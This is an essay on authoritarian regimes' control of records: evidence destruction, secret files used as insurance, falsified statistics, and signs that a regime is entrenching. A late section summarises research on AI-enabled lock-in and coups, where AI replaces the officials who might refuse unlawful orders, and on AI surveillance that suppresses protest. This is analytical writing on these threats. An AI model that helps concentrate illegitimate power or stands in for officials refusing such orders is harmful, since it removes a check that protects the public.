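Having the evidence does not guarantee that anyone will use it. An Indonesian commission of inquiry identified more than 100 suspects in the violence in East Timor in 1999, including General Wiranto, the head of the armed forces. Prosecutors in Jakarta tried 18 people, none of them from the high command. David Cohen's chapter in *Law in Peace Negotiations* (2010) describes how the prosecutors left out available incriminating evidence, called colleagues of the accused as witnesses and questioned them as if for the defence. Cohen concludes from tribunals in East Timor, Sierra Leone and Cambodia that political will matters more than any other factor.

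Politicians may also prefer to keep the proof secret. *A Model of Transparency Regimes* shows why even a leader with nothing to hide might keep the secret-police files closed. Opening them would force out an opponent who had been an informer. While they stay closed, voters suspect the opponent, which makes him easier to beat.

### Regimes that fell with their files burnt

Some regimes have burned their files and fallen anyway, which is the simplest objection to the argument that losing the record makes a regime harder to remove. *Management of Intelligence Archives of Fallen Authoritarian Regimes* (Blum, 2013) reports that East Germany's foreign intelligence service began destroying its records on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened. Four months later the communists lost a free election. But the officials were burning files because they already expected to lose power, so the case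 cannot show what would have happened if they had destroyed them ten years earlier.

South Africa provides a better test, because its security offices had been destroying files long before the purge of the 1990s. *'They should have destroyed more'* (Harris, 2000) traces the army's rules for routinely destroying classified papers to 1971 at the latest. By 1982 the intelligence service let its divisions clear out unneeded records every year. This did not prevent the end of apartheid, but apartheid was written into public law, so people could know about it without seeing secret files. Destroying files might protect a regime better if its worst acts were hidden.

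### Rulers who stay because they fear trial

The argument assumes that a regime is more secure when its officials have less to fear. But officials who fear prison may cling to power, which would make the regime harder to remove. Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) summarizes a study by the political scientists Monika Nalepa and Emilia Powell, who concluded that a dictator guilty of atrocities has almost no chance of resigning when the International Criminal Court is strong.

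*Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015) found a similar effect in personalist dictatorships, where power depends on one leader more than on a party or an army. These regimes were less likely to become democracies when neighbouring countries prosecuted human rights abusers. The prosecutions did not deter other dictatorships from democratizing, perhaps because their leaders expected to keep enough influence to protect themselves. According to *Law in Peace Negotiations*, the South African judge Richard Goldstone thought that "the transition would never have happened" without the offer of amnesty.

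If this is right, destroying evidence could lead a ruler to leave sooner by making retirement safer. It could also help him stay by making his officials more willing to shoot protesters. None of these studies shows which effect is larger. Destroying evidence more clearly weakens accountability. South Africa offered amnesty only to people who fully disclosed what they had done, and someone who knew the evidence against him was gone had less reason to confess.

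### Secret files as insurance

A ruler who gives up power in return for an amnesty can no longer enforce the bargain. If he expects the new government to break its promise, he has good reason to stay. *Infiltration as insurance* (Nalepa 2007) argues that Eastern Europe's communists could solve this problem because their secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition. Opposition leaders suspected that some of their colleagues had informed, but only the communists knew who and how many. If the new government prosecuted the communists, the files might come out and ruin its own members.

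In simplified form, let *G* be what the new government would gain by prosecuting, *L* what it would lose if the files exposed its own people, and *q* the probability it gives to that exposure. It keeps its promise if

qL > G

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the government holds back as long as it puts the risk above 25%.

This insurance works only while the files exist and stay secret. Once they are public, the old regime can no longer threaten to release them. If it burns them and the opposition finds out, *q* falls to zero. A regime that relies on this protection should therefore guard its files instead of destroying them. The threat is also believable, because former rulers who now compete in elections can gain votes by embarrassing their opponents.

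Nalepa's book *Skeletons in the closet* supports the theory with interviews with politicians, archival evidence and survey experiments in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. She also tries to explain why the communists' successors themselves sometimes passed laws against former collaborators, a puzzle described in New Books Network's *Monika Nalepa on Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Europe*. She argues that they expected to lose the next election and preferred a mild law of their own to a harsh one from their opponents.

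The file on the informer Bolek, which experts linked to Lech Wałęsa, partly fits the theory. It came from the flat of General Czesław Kiszczak, a former police chief who had negotiated with Solidarity in 1989. Cultures of History's *The Bolek Affair* describes how Polish nationalists took it as proof of a secret pact between former dissidents and the security service. Kiszczak must have thought the file worth keeping, but that does not prove he threatened Wałęsa with it.

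Nalepa also applies the model to Colombia, where right-wing paramilitaries disarmed surprisingly quickly in the 2000s. When the Constitutional Court threatened the lenient terms they had been promised, their leaders revealed links between paramilitaries and senior officials. She acknowledges that the leaders had other protection too, since some still had armed followers and access to drug money.

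In her account, secret files help a regime leave power and delay justice afterwards, which contradicts the claim that monopolizing records always prolongs rule. But the model covers rulers already under enough pressure to negotiate, and a regime with tighter control of information may never face that much pressure.

### Falsehoods that mislead the ruler

A dictator who punishes bad news receives less of it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell whether they support him. Subordinates also exaggerate their achievements, as Chinese officials did when reporting harvests during the Great Leap Forward.

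Informers can partly make up for this. Harrison (2019) explains that Soviet informers warned the state about small signs of dissent before they grew. Censors suppressed all mention of the informer network, but people widely knew it existed. Knowing about it gave everyone a reason to hide their opinions from the state, and probably made it harder for opponents to trust one another. Rulers also cannot always act on a warning, as in East Germany, where the Stasi's informers could not save the government.

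### Keeping true books and false ones

A regime may avoid misleading itself by keeping accurate figures for its own use and publishing false ones, or none. Russia's statistics agency kept recording the deaths it no longer published. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party leader and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he preferred data on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

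A regime can publish false figures and keep accurate ones for itself if the falsification happens at the top, after honest officials have collected the data. If local officials falsify the data first, the regime may have no accurate figures. Punishing honest statisticians makes this more likely. Stalin received an accurate census in 1937, but after the executions of census officials, his next statisticians had good reason to produce the total he had already announced.

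AI monitoring could make it easier for a regime to keep accurate private records while publishing false ones. Software can estimate economic activity from payments, phone locations and camera footage without relying on mayors to report their own performance. It also needs fewer clerks, so fewer people could leak the true figures. But officials can still interfere with the equipment. In 2017 a court in the Chinese city of Xi'an jailed environmental officials who had stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors. An accurate database is also an attractive target for theft, as the theft of Russia's death records showed.

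Opinions are harder to monitor than movements or purchases. A model that analyzes private messages has access only to what people think is safe to write. If its developers trained it on censored text, its results may also be wrong, as they were for the headline programs built on Baidu's encyclopaedia. A ruler is therefore more likely to learn from AI that a factory has closed than what its workers think of him.

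### Evidence on AI and permanent rule

Some researchers think AI could make a political order nearly permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI systems could preserve a ruler's aims exactly and enforce them without ageing or changing sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could seize power by using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler has needed until now. Both works reason mainly from what future systems might be able to do. The second also draws on the history of coups, but it has no past case of the kind it describes.

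Officials sometimes refuse orders to destroy or falsify records. Some South African files survived because staff disobeyed such orders. A senior American official refused to record about 6,300 living immigrants as dead, but another office then did so. If software carried out these orders, fewer people would be able to refuse or keep a copy.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, has more direct evidence about political control. They found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The study covers local protests over a few years, so it doesn't show that AI can keep a regime in power for generations. None of these three works measures how much control over records adds to a regime's hold on power.

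### Reading record control as a warning

Records disappear for several reasons, and an observer can look for different signs of each.

| Reason | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | The state still collects the data but hides embarrassing results, and it pursues people who hold copies or publish rival figures |
| Ordinary secrecy | Long-standing written rules cover dull files as well as damaging ones |
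| Panic before a fall | Sudden orders, during negotiations or unrest, target files that incriminate officials |
| Budget cuts | Collection stops too, harmless series disappear along with sensitive ones, and outsiders are free to take over the work |

These signs can easily mislead, as they can in South Africa's case. The country's statistics office routinely destroyed census returns to protect confidentiality, which looks like ordinary secrecy. The State Archives Service investigated many cases of unauthorized destruction before 1990, most of which involved accidents such as fires and floods. According to Harris, it never found a case in which officials had deliberately destroyed evidence. Yet the government had a policy of destroying classified papers across all departments, which the service did not discover until 1991.

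Nobody has counted how often each explanation is wrong, but an invented example shows why false alarms would be common. Suppose that 10 of 200 governments are becoming entrenched, and 8 of those 10 withdraw embarrassing data. Another 57 of the remaining 190 also withdraw such data, for reasons such as secrecy or lack of money. An observer who treats every withdrawal as a sign of entrenchment will be right in 8 of 65 cases, or about 12%.

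Now suppose she waits until a government also threatens people who hold independent copies, and that six of the entrenching governments and 10 of the others do so. She is then right 6 times out of 16, or about 38%, but she misses four of the entrenching governments instead of two.

Waiting for stronger evidence also delays any response. In Nicaragua, Ortega's government jailed his main rivals before the 2021 election, more than a year before it began deleting opponents from the civil registry.
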